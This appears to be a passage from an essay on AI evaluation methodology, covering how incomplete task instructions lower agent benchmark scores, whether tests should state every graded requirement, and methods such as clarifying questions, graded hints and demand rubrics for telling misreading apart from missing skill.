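| Pu and colleagues | A model deleted one or two pieces of the instructions | A simulated user with the original instructions | Claude Opus 4.5 on MCP-Atlas: 100% full, 47% reduced, 78% reduced with questions |
| Huang and colleagues | A model drafted versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing, and the researchers reviewed them | Nobody | Average of 20 model and harness pairs: 76.5% full, between 0.0% and 33.7% reduced |
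| Kim and colleagues | A model sorted each issue into fields, most of which were left out, and rephrased the rest as a chat message | Nobody | Average of seven models: 46.8% full, 40.4% reduced |
| Vijayvargiya and colleagues | A model summarised each issue and held back the details | A simulated user with the full issue, the developers' hints and a list of files to change | Claude Sonnet 4 with questions reached 89% of its full-information result |

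Deleting words from a task can produce a different task instead of an unclear one. Pu and colleagues give the example of a request to find all users between the ages of 18 and 34. Without the ages, an agent that lists all users has done what the user asked. To catch such cases, they had agents attempt each reduced task several times. They discarded a task if every attempt failed but reached the same result, and a model judged that this result satisfied the reduced request. This check removed 18 of 233 candidates from TheAgentCompany.

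Huang and colleagues graded separately whether the agent finished the work and whether it obeyed the constraints, and a run succeeded only if the agent did both. With full instructions, agents finished 77.0 per cent of runs and obeyed the constraints in 98.7 per cent. When the instructions left out the constraints, agents finished 77.5 per cent, but none of the 2,880 runs succeeded, because the grader still enforced them. In one scheduling task, for example, the full request forbade access to certain material and the reduced request didn't mention it.

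The agents plainly follow such rules when they know them, but it is much less clear that they should have guessed them. If nothing else in the task marked the material as off limits, an agent that used it may have read the request reasonably, and the result looks like the age example that Pu and colleagues would have excluded. Huang and colleagues could have settled this by giving the same reduced request to a group of people, but they tested only models.

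The losses were much smaller for coding requests. The seven models that Kim and colleagues tested lost between 4.0 and 8.0 points, and rewriting the full issues in a casual style made no significant difference. The content mattered more. On bug reports, removing the reproduction steps, the details of the user's computer and other extras lowered four models' scores by 1.8 points in total. Removing the *desired behaviour*, which is what the program should do instead, lowered them by another 8 points. The seven models didn't include the strongest available ones.

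### What a pair of scores separates

If the missing text affects only interpretation, the reduced score is the full score multiplied by the share of runs with the right interpretation, as with wording (a) of the nugget puzzle. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for instance, solved 53.9 per cent of the full coding items and 45.9 per cent of the reduced ones. On that assumption, it interpreted the reduced request correctly in about 85 per cent of runs (45.9 / 53.9), and its other failures were in execution.

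Model rankings can also change when instructions are less complete. With full instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models that Huang and colleagues tested. They came fourth and fifth when results were averaged over the reduced versions. Running only the full versions would have shown which models work best from complete instructions, so a company whose staff write vague instructions might have bought the wrong model based on those results.

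The division is only approximate, because the full text may also help with the method. Some of the original SWE-bench issues describe the fix, so cutting sentences from them removes scaffolding as well as clarification. This may explain part of DeepSeek's 15 per cent loss.

Repeated attempts distort the figure in the other direction. Pu and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded. Suppose a request has two equally likely readings, and a system picks one at random and executes it perfectly. The person who sent the request gets one run, which will be right half the time, but the system will pass the task 87.5 per cent of the time, because it fails only if all three guesses are wrong (1 − 0.5³).

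The way tasks were selected also affects the scores. Pu and colleagues kept an MCP-Atlas task only if Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had each solved it at least once. Those three scored exactly 100 per cent on the full tasks, while two models not used for selection scored 87 and 93. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models used for selection scored between 88 and 96, which suggests that models lose a few points just by repeating the same tasks. Half of the reduced MCP-Atlas tasks are ones on which agents had failed every trial, so a reduced score near 50 per cent was almost guaranteed. The fall from 100 to 47 shows that the missing details mattered on these tasks, but not how often a missing detail would matter in ordinary use.

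### Whether to state every graded requirement

Many evaluators hold that a test should state everything it grades. OpenAI's reviewers counted items in SWE-bench Verified as faulty if the tests enforced details that the description left open, and SWE-Bench Pro used human writers to add missing requirements to its items. On this view, failing an undisclosed requirement shows only that the system guessed differently from the person who wrote the tests.

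Others reply that complete instructions stop a test from measuring one of the skills that make a developer useful. An auditor of coding benchmarks made this case after asking GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of Git, a program for recording and restoring versions of files. The result passed some simple tests but let users record and modify files outside the project's folder, a fault called *repository escape*, which the instructions had not mentioned.

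The auditor admitted that a test for repository escape would be judged too strict in a formal audit. Adding a sentence that forbids escape would make the test fair, but if evaluators point out every such danger in advance, the system only has to follow instructions and write code, without having to think of the dangers as a developer must. The auditor believes this helps to explain why benchmark scores have improved faster than practical usefulness, and recommends leaving out requirements that a human developer would find obvious. GPT-5.2-codex, a stronger model, did better overall but still allowed repository escape in 75 per cent of what seems to have been only a few runs.

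The two camps disagree less than it first appears. Nobody would call the name `get_annotation` in the pyreverse item obvious, so the auditor would presumably state it. The disagreement is over requirements that a competent person might supply unprompted. Evaluators can apply the ideal-solver criterion to these once they have decided what background to expect of the solver. An ideal solver familiar with version control knows that Git refuses to add a file from outside the repository, and that hardly anyone wants a restore command to overwrite unrelated files. A sentence forbidding repository escape would give this solver no new information, so it would be scaffolding, and the auditor has a good reason to omit it.

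The word "minimal" weakens that reason, because a developer who took the request for a learning exercise might sensibly leave out protections that a real tool needs. The best way to check is to give the same instructions to, say, ten developers. If nine of them prevent repository escape, a system that allows it has missed something that competent people see, but if only three do, the instructions should state the requirement. The auditor reported no such comparison, so the 75 per cent doesn't show that GPT-5.2-codex was more careless than a person would have been.

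It also helps to ask whether a reasonable user could want the opposite. Plenty of people might want a list of users of all ages, so an agent can't infer the age limit. A real request to a coding agent may contain both kinds of gap. In Kim and colleagues' example, "Server crashes on empty input, fix it", anyone can infer that the server should stop crashing, but one user might want an error message and another an empty result. Models lost 8 points when the desired behaviour was left out, probably because they sometimes missed the obvious and sometimes guessed wrong about open choices, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

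When a task leaves out a requirement, a system can fail to meet it for different reasons. GPT-5.2-codex may have overlooked files outside the folder, or it may have tried to block them and made a mistake. Running the task again with the requirement stated would show which. If the model then blocks those files every time, it failed the original task because it didn't notice the danger. Evaluators should report the two results separately, since a combined score would hide the distinction the auditor cares about. The tests should also accept any sensible protection, whether the program stops with an error or skips the file.

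An evaluator could also describe the circumstances without naming the danger: "People will use this tool on projects that they have downloaded from strangers." Someone without technical expertise could write that sentence. It makes clear that "minimal" does not excuse an unsafe program, but the solver still has to work out what a stranger's project might do.

### Letting the system ask

Evaluators can also leave out details and let the agent ask for them. In the test that Pu and colleagues built, another model plays the user. It has the original instructions, answers questions about the deleted details and otherwise tells the agent to use its best judgement. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 lost 53 points with reduced instructions and recovered 31 of them when it could ask questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 scored 88 per cent with full instructions, 69 with reduced ones and 91 when it could ask about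 the missing details.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 79 per cent on the same reduced tasks whether or not it could ask questions, and it asked in only 11 per cent of runs. The score of an agent that may ask questions therefore depends partly on how readily it asks, which can change with how the user is described. When Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 that the user was sitting with it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs. When they described the user as a very busy executive, it asked 124 and recovered less of its lost performance.

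To recover a missing detail, a system must notice the gap, ask a useful question and use the answer. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tried to measure these abilities separately. To test how well models used answers, they told each model in the prompt that the user was holding back details and instructed it to ask, so it did not have to notice the gap itself. Claude Sonnet 4 then came within 11 per cent of the result it got with full information, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54 per cent of its full-information result.

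In a separate experiment, models received either a full issue or a summary and could decide whether to ask questions. Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 74 per cent of cases when the prompt merely permitted questions, and in 89 per cent when it strongly encouraged them. Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question. With encouragement, Llama 3.1 asked questions about more than 90 per cent of the full issues, which needed none. Even Sonnet 4's result may slightly overstate its skill, because the summaries were short and left out code and error messages. A model could do well by asking whenever an issue looks brief, without identifying what was missing.

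A simulated user can give away the method just as a prompt can. The one in Vijayvargiya and colleagues' study would, if asked, name the files that the developers had changed. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 59.5 per cent of the issues on which it obtained file locations and 37.9 per cent of the others. For Sonnet 4, the figures were 67.2 and 60.8 per cent. The models chose when to ask, so the two groups of issues may differ in difficulty, but the locations probably helped the weaker model search the code. SWE-Bench Pro's requirements give the same help when they name a file. A simulated user is less likely to give away the method if it is given only the information that the person making the request would have.

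Questions also can't reveal a gap that the system hasn't noticed. Huang and colleagues recorded when agents asked for information, although nobody answered, and estimated the effect of an answer by replacing each run in which an agent had asked with that agent's average result under full instructions. If *C* is 1 for a run with a question and 0 otherwise, *J* is the run's actual result and *F* is the full-information average, the estimated result is

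(1 − *C*) × *J* + *C* × *F*

The estimate assumes that the answer would restore all the missing information. It raised success from 12.5 to 36.6 per cent where the goal was missing, but only from 0.0 to 3.2 per cent where the constraints were missing. Since no run in the second group had succeeded, the whole 3.2 points must come from runs in which the agent asked a question. Agents succeeded in about 76 per cent of runs with full information, so if they asked equally often on easy and hard tasks, they must have asked in only about 4 per cent of runs in that group.

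Letting a system ask questions is more useful for open choices than for requirements it may not think of. If it doesn't know what a server should return for empty input, it can tell that something is missing, and even an excellent developer would have to check. In the Git example, a system that doesn't think of files outside the folder won't ask about them, because the request seems complete, and one that does can simply block access to them.

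A system might also ask, "What else should the program guard against?" A helpful simulated user would reply with the full list of dangers, which would turn the item back into the version that states every requirement. The simulated user should answer questions about particular choices but decline to give the list.

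## How to check whether a rewrite is still the same test

An evaluator can judge an added sentence by asking whether an ideal solver would need it and whether a clerk could have written it. Both answers depend on the evaluator's own reading of the item, which may be unreliable if they have just watched a system fail. Trials show how a rewrite changes real scores, but any single trial can make a missing skill look like a misreading, so evaluators have to combine them.

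### Adding detail a little at a time

One check is to write an item at several levels of detail, score the system on each, and see where the score rises. If the score jumps once the wording makes clear what to produce and then stays level, the earlier failures were probably misreadings. If the score keeps rising as the wording adds solution steps, the system probably lacked a method.

Zi and colleagues designed their programming experiment, PartialOrderEval, to draw curves of this kind. Each problem has 41 prompts. The barest gives only the start of the program, with the function's name and inputs, and no description. The fullest is the step-by-step description that GPT-4.1 wrote from the solution. The other 39 are cut-down versions of the fullest, either summaries of 10 to 200 words or copies with some paragraphs or sentences missing. The order is "partial" because only some pairs have a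 clear ranking: a 100-word summary has more detail than a 50-word one, but neither has a definite place next to a copy that lacks half its sentences. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scored as follows:

| Prompt | HumanEval (164 problems) | Parallel problems from ParEval (60) |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| Summary of up to 200 words | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| Fullest description | 86.0% | 96.7% |
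| The benchmark's original prompt | 86.6% | 66.7% |

On HumanEval, the model scored 79.9 per cent with a summary of at most 50 words and 86.0 per cent with one of 100 words, the same as with the fullest description. We would expect this from a model that could already write the functions and only needed to know which one to write. On the parallel problems, the score was still rising at the fullest description. Zi and colleagues take the slow rise as a sign that these problems are harder, but it would also fit a model that lacked the method and was getting it piece by piece from the descriptions.

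The curve can't be used to choose between these explanations because it orders prompts by length. Every summary comes from a text based on the solution, so a short one may be mostly method, as the 25-word summary of the running-totals problem is. Evaluators would learn more by first adding details that clarify the question, then details that help answer it. For the nugget puzzle, the sequence could be the vague question in (a), the same question with "above 30" added, the precise question in (b), the hint in (c) and the steps in (d). A rise up to (b) would then point to the clearer question, and a later rise to help with the answer.

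A flat curve also needs careful interpretation, because a system that can work out the task without the description will score about the same however badly the evaluator words it. The model solved 29 of the 60 parallel problems with no description, presumably because a name such as `prefixSum` reveals the task or because it had seen the problems in training. Small changes in score are also weak evidence. The drop on HumanEval from 92.1 to 86.0 per cent is ten problems, and the model answered each prompt only once.

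### Having the system restate the task

An evaluator can ask the system to describe the task before starting it, and compare the description with the intended task. The same request could be added to any task, so it counts as general advice under METR's rule, not a hint.

Shi, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Solve Olympiad Programming?*, used a prompt like this on 307 USA Computing Olympiad problems. It told models to restate the problem in plain English, sketch a solution, write it as pseudocode and then write the program. The extra steps didn't raise scores significantly, so they probably revealed little of the solution, but they made the replies easier to analyse. Shi and colleagues attributed three of five typical GPT-4 failures on the easiest problems to misunderstanding the problem, one to the input format and one to a bad approach.

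One misunderstanding was in "The Lost Cow". A farmer at position *x* on a line looks for a cow by walking to *x* + 1, then to *x* − 2, then to *x* + 4, and so on until he reaches her, and the program has to calculate how far he walks. GPT-4 restated these positions correctly but added that each leg is twice as long as the one before, which is false, since the first three legs have lengths 1, 3 and 6. Its plan moved the farmer by 1, −2 and 4 from his current position each time, which takes him to *x* + 1, *x* − 1 and *x* + 3. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4 to measure from the starting point, it wrote a correct program.

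An evaluator who read only the first lines of that restatement would have concluded that GPT-4 had understood the task. A system can copy an item's wording into its restatement and then work from a different interpretation. It's better to ask for something the system can't copy, such as the acceptable answers in a tiny case. For a shop with boxes of 3 and 5, the impossible totals are 1, 2, 4 and 7. A system that takes wording (a) literally should accept all four, and one looking for the largest should accept only 7.

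The example also shows that a misreading doesn't prove the item is unclear. The positions were in the problem and GPT-4 repeated them, so an ideal solver had everything it needed. Adding "measured from the starting point" would count as help with reading. This check doesn't work on items like those in ARC-AGI-1, where the solver has to infer the rule from examples, because a system that can state the task correctly has already solved most of the problem.

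### Comparing who gains

School examiners have long had to change tests without changing what the tests measure. They distinguish an *accommodation*, which removes an obstacle without changing the ability being tested, from a *modification*, which changes that ability. Large print on a mathematics paper is an accommodation for a student with poor sight, but reading the text aloud in a reading test is a modification, because the student no longer has to read. Examiners expect an accommodation to help mainly the students who faced the obstacle, so large print should do little for someone who could already see the page.

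An evaluator can look for the same pattern in AI systems by giving two or more of them both wordings. This is easier than with people, since a fresh run has no memory of the earlier wording. The scores in this table are invented:

| Wording | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 70 |
| Clarified | 75 | 74 |
| Clarified, with a hint | 90 | 92 |

Clarifying the item adds 35 points to A's score and 4 to B's, which suggests that A had misread it and B had not. The hint adds a similar amount to each score, 15 points for A and 18 for B, as we would expect if both systems understood the question and found it hard. If the evaluator had used only the original wording, B would have looked far better than A, though the two score almost the same once they attempt the same task.

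However, the first two rows would look the same if nobody had misread anything. Suppose A understands the nugget puzzle but doesn't know when to stop searching, while B nearly always does. A rewrite containing the hint about six totals in a row could then raise A from 40 to 75 and B from 70 to 74. A hint often helps the weaker solver most, as the list of steps did in the sales example, because the stronger one already knows what it reveals. The comparison shows that the rewrite removed some obstacle for A, but not whether the obstacle was in the reading or in the mathematics. Just as a school knows which students have poor sight before it hands out large print, the evaluator needs a diagnosis that doesn't depend on the gain in the score.

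Wrong answers can show which task a system was attempting. A system that answers "1" to the nugget puzzle was probably answering the literal question, whereas one that answers 37 was looking for the largest total and stopped too early. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people and models do what an instruction asks or fall back on a familiar task, in this case deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The experiment used sentences for which the two tasks have opposite answers, so that each answer would indicate which task the person or model had done. In one item, the passage says that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, and the instruction asks whether the passage shares many words with "A female rabbit is called a buck". The answer is yes, but someone who checks whether the sentence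 follows from the passage will answer no.

People mostly followed the instruction, but several models, including T0++ and Flan-T5, often did the familiar task instead. These are old models, but the design would work with any system. An evaluator who suspects a particular misreading should pick items where that misreading leads to a different answer.

An evaluator can estimate how much a clarification should raise the score by counting the runs in which the model misread the original wording. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 runs with the original wording and 75 of 100 with the new one. If the model would have passed the misread runs at the same rate as the rest, misreading explains the whole gain only if about 47 of the 60 failures show signs of it. If only 20 do, the model read the task correctly in 80 runs and passed half of them, so clarification should raise its score to about 50. The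 evaluator then has to find another explanation for the other 25 points. The new wording may have given away some of the method.

### Giving models what people were given

When evaluators compare a system with people, the two may have received different amounts of explanation. A dispute about grammar shows how much this can matter. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested language models on sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". The inner verb, "holds", has to agree with "man". The paper compared the probabilities each model gave to the correct and incorrect forms of the verb.

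Lakretz and colleagues found that four versions of GPT-2 made hardly any mistakes on the inner verb when the sentence didn't include "near the cabinet". When it did, every model they tested chose the wrong form more than half the time if "man" stood between two plural nouns. They concluded that such models have a shortcoming in processing nested structure. People did better than chance on similar sentences in an earlier experiment that Lakretz also led.

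*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) tested 61 Italian students, who judged whether sentences were acceptable. Each student saw 540 sentences over two sessions. Each session began with 40 practice trials that covered every type of sentence in the experiment, and the students learned after every trial whether they had answered correctly. The language models had no practice and no feedback.

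The cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen objected to this difference in 2022. When he gave large language models a short prompt with example sentences, they did better than the people had. He also reexamined the human results and, according to the review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), found that even after training, people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures.

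The objection is reasonable because a model may not recognise a bare sentence as a test. Webson and colleagues summarise Lampinen's argument that a model trained on an enormous mixture of text might reasonably follow a question with a blank line for someone to fill in, or with a joke about the question. Feedback can make the task clear even when the instructions are wrong. In a small pilot, Webson and colleagues told students to judge whether one sentence paraphrased another, but marked their answers by whether the second followed from the first. One participant worked out the real rule from the marks alone. Another, who was told to judge grammar instead, never settled on one task.

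But practice can also teach the skill being tested. The Italian students had hundreds of chances to get better at spotting one kind of mistake, and people who start near chance and then improve may be learning the skill or only getting used to an odd task. For this reason, some researchers leave examples out. *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) gave models almost the same instructions as people but no examples, because it studied knowledge from training rather than what a model picks up during the test. Webson and colleagues think examples are probably the better way to find out what a model can do, but they would not ignore results without them.

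Evaluators can test whether examples clarify a task or teach it. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates *task recognition*, in which a model identifies a familiar task from the examples, from *task learning*, in which it learns a new rule from pairs of questions and answers. If examples only help a model recognise the task, they should help almost as much when their answers are wrong. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min and colleagues found that models could perform tasks without relying on the link between the questions and answers in their examples.

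But this test is too strict for an ambiguous item. Suppose an evaluator adds one solved example to wording (a): "With boxes of 3 and 5, the answer is 7." The example shows that the asker wants the largest impossible total, but only because 7 is correct. If the evaluator replaced 7 with a wrong answer, the example would no longer clarify the question, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the original example taught a skill.

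A better comparison uses one example that gives only the answer and another that also shows the working. "The answer is 7" clarifies the question. "You can buy 8, 9 and 10, so you can buy everything after that, and the answer is 7" also shows how to know when to stop. For the nested sentences, an evaluator could give the models only easy examples, which show what the task is, and test them on hard ones.

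### Rating what each wording demands

Evaluators can also have both wordings rated for the skills they require. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 rubrics for rating test items this way. Each rubric covers one demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, and defines levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. A language model applied all 18 rubrics to each of 16,108 items from 63 tasks. Zhou and colleagues report that the model's ratings agreed well with people's.

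The rubrics give very different profiles to items that are hard for different reasons. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while she was away might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and at 0 for quantitative reasoning. Some scales cover features of the test itself. *Volume* is high when an item contains many small tasks, such as ten additions that all have to be right or a long list of Tower of Hanoi moves. *Unguessability*, an additional scale from 0 to 100, is lower for multiple-choice questions, so it would fall if wording (b) were changed to "Which of these totals can't you buy?"

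Zhou and colleagues use the ratings to explain what benchmarks measure and to predict which items a system will pass. If a system has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) on four scales and an item has demands (0, 4, 1, 0), the system should fail the item because the second demand exceeds its ability. Comparing the ratings for two wordings of one item would show how a rewrite has changed its demands. Clarification should lower the demands for reading and guessing intentions and leave the others alone. *Scales++* (2025), which adapts the rubrics to choose small sets of test items, includes scales for verbal comprehension, identifying relevant information and mind modelling. If the rating for quantitative reasoning also falls, the rewrite probably supplies part of the solution.

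The scales may be too coarse to register a single hint. Six levels cover everything from no demand to the hardest problems, so wordings (b) and (c) might well get the same rating for quantitative reasoning. A rater also has to decide what an item asks before rating it. A model that read (a) literally would give it almost no quantitative demand, since "1" is a correct answer, and (b) would then look like a harder item instead of a clearer one. The evaluator would at least learn that the two wordings set different tasks. Agreement between people and a model about whole items doesn't show that either can detect a small difference between two versions of one item. When experienced engineers judged whether coding tasks were defective, they agreed on only 62 per cent of them, so several raters should see the wordings separately, without knowing which is the rewrite.

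### Counting hints

An evaluator can measure how much help a system needs instead of whether it passes. Educational psychologists call this *graded prompting*. In the 1980s Ann Brown and Joseph Campione gave children who were stuck on a problem a fixed series of hints, each more explicit than the last, and counted how many each child needed. For the nugget puzzle, the series might begin with "Could a larger number also be impossible?", go on to "How would you know when to stop looking?" and end with the hint in (c). Of two systems that fail (b), one might need one hint and the other three, a difference that pass/fail scores would not show.

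Shi and colleagues tried something similar in 2024 with human tutors. They chose 15 problems that neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 had solved with any method they tested, 13 of them from the easiest tier of the contest. A tutor who had the solution discussed the model's mistakes with it. The model could write up to five programs in a session and test one of them, and it had three attempts at each problem. GPT-4 solved 13 of the 15 problems and GPT-3.5 solved none. Shi and colleagues concluded that when two models fail the same problem, one may need only one correction to solve it while the other fundamentally misunderstands it.

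Unusually, the rules for the tutors banned most clarification and allowed some scaffolding. Tutors could mention general concepts or data structures that might be useful, work through a sample input, and say briefly where the program had gone wrong. They could not supply the correct algorithm, point to the faulty lines, or explain either the problem or the model's misunderstanding of it. The rules were also hard to keep to. In one problem, the tutor asked whether GPT-4 could use the existing order of some cows to calculate the number of steps directly, a question that contains much of the solution.

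The old objection to such experiments is named after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse succeeded only when it could see someone who knew the answer. The questioner unconsciously relaxed at the right number of taps, and the horse stopped. A tutor who knows the solution may also steer a model without meaning to. Even a plain "no" can be a large hint. If a system answers 37 to the nugget puzzle and is told that the answer is higher, it only has to continue its list to the next gap, 43, and can get the right answer without working out why that gap is the last.

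In each attempt, GPT-4's tutors could look at up to five draft programs before the model had to commit to one, so part of the improvement may have come from the tutors' choices about what to reject. But GPT-3.5 solved nothing with the same help, so the hints didn't amount to complete solutions. GPT-4 had also failed these problems when it could revise its program after seeing the results of the sample tests, so more attempts alone weren't enough. The help raised only the stronger model's score, whereas a hint that reveals something only the weaker system lacks would raise only the weaker system's score. An evaluator therefore can't tell a hint from a clarification by which system gains more.

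Pfungst's remedy was to use questioners who didn't know the answer. An evaluator can do the same by writing the hints in advance and giving every system the same series, regardless of its replies. STaD does something close to this by revealing the intermediate answers one at a time, and its control, which replaces those answers with placeholders, helps show how much of the gain comes from the content of the hints. Another control would send the system the same number of messages, each saying only "check your work". If it does as well with those, the gain came from the extra attempts rather than the hints.

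Wrong hints are another useful control. In *Give me a hint*, Agrawal, Singla and colleagues (2024) gave models hints on advanced mathematics problems and found that the models were sensitive to misleading ones. If a system follows a false hint as readily as a true one, its success with the true hint mainly shows that it follows hints.

### The checks in order, on the nugget puzzle

It makes sense to start with the checks that need no runs and leave the hints until last, when the only failures left are ones that clearer wording can't explain. For the nugget puzzle, the order might be as follows.

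1. Compare the wordings on paper. The ideal-solver question already separates (b), which clarifies, from (c) and (d), which help with the method. Raters who see the wordings separately should find that quantitative reasoning falls sharply in (d) and perhaps a little in (c).
2. Run (a) several times, asking which totals would be acceptable answers for boxes of 3 and 5. A system that lists 1, 2, 4 and 7 and then answers "1" has read the question literally. One that says 7 and then answers 37 has understood it, and clarifying it further won't help.
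3. Run (a) and (b) on several systems and with several sets of boxes. The gain should be about as large as the number of misreadings in step 2 predicts. An example with only its answer, added to (a), should raise the score by about as much as (b) does.
4. Give the systems that still fail (b) a fixed series of hints, ending with the one in (c), and report how many each needed. A pass with (c) counts as a pass with help.
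5. If (c) or (d) is already in use, run it unchanged with boxes of 8 and 9, for which six totals in a row are too few. A system that still gives the right answer, 55, has not relied on the wording for the method.
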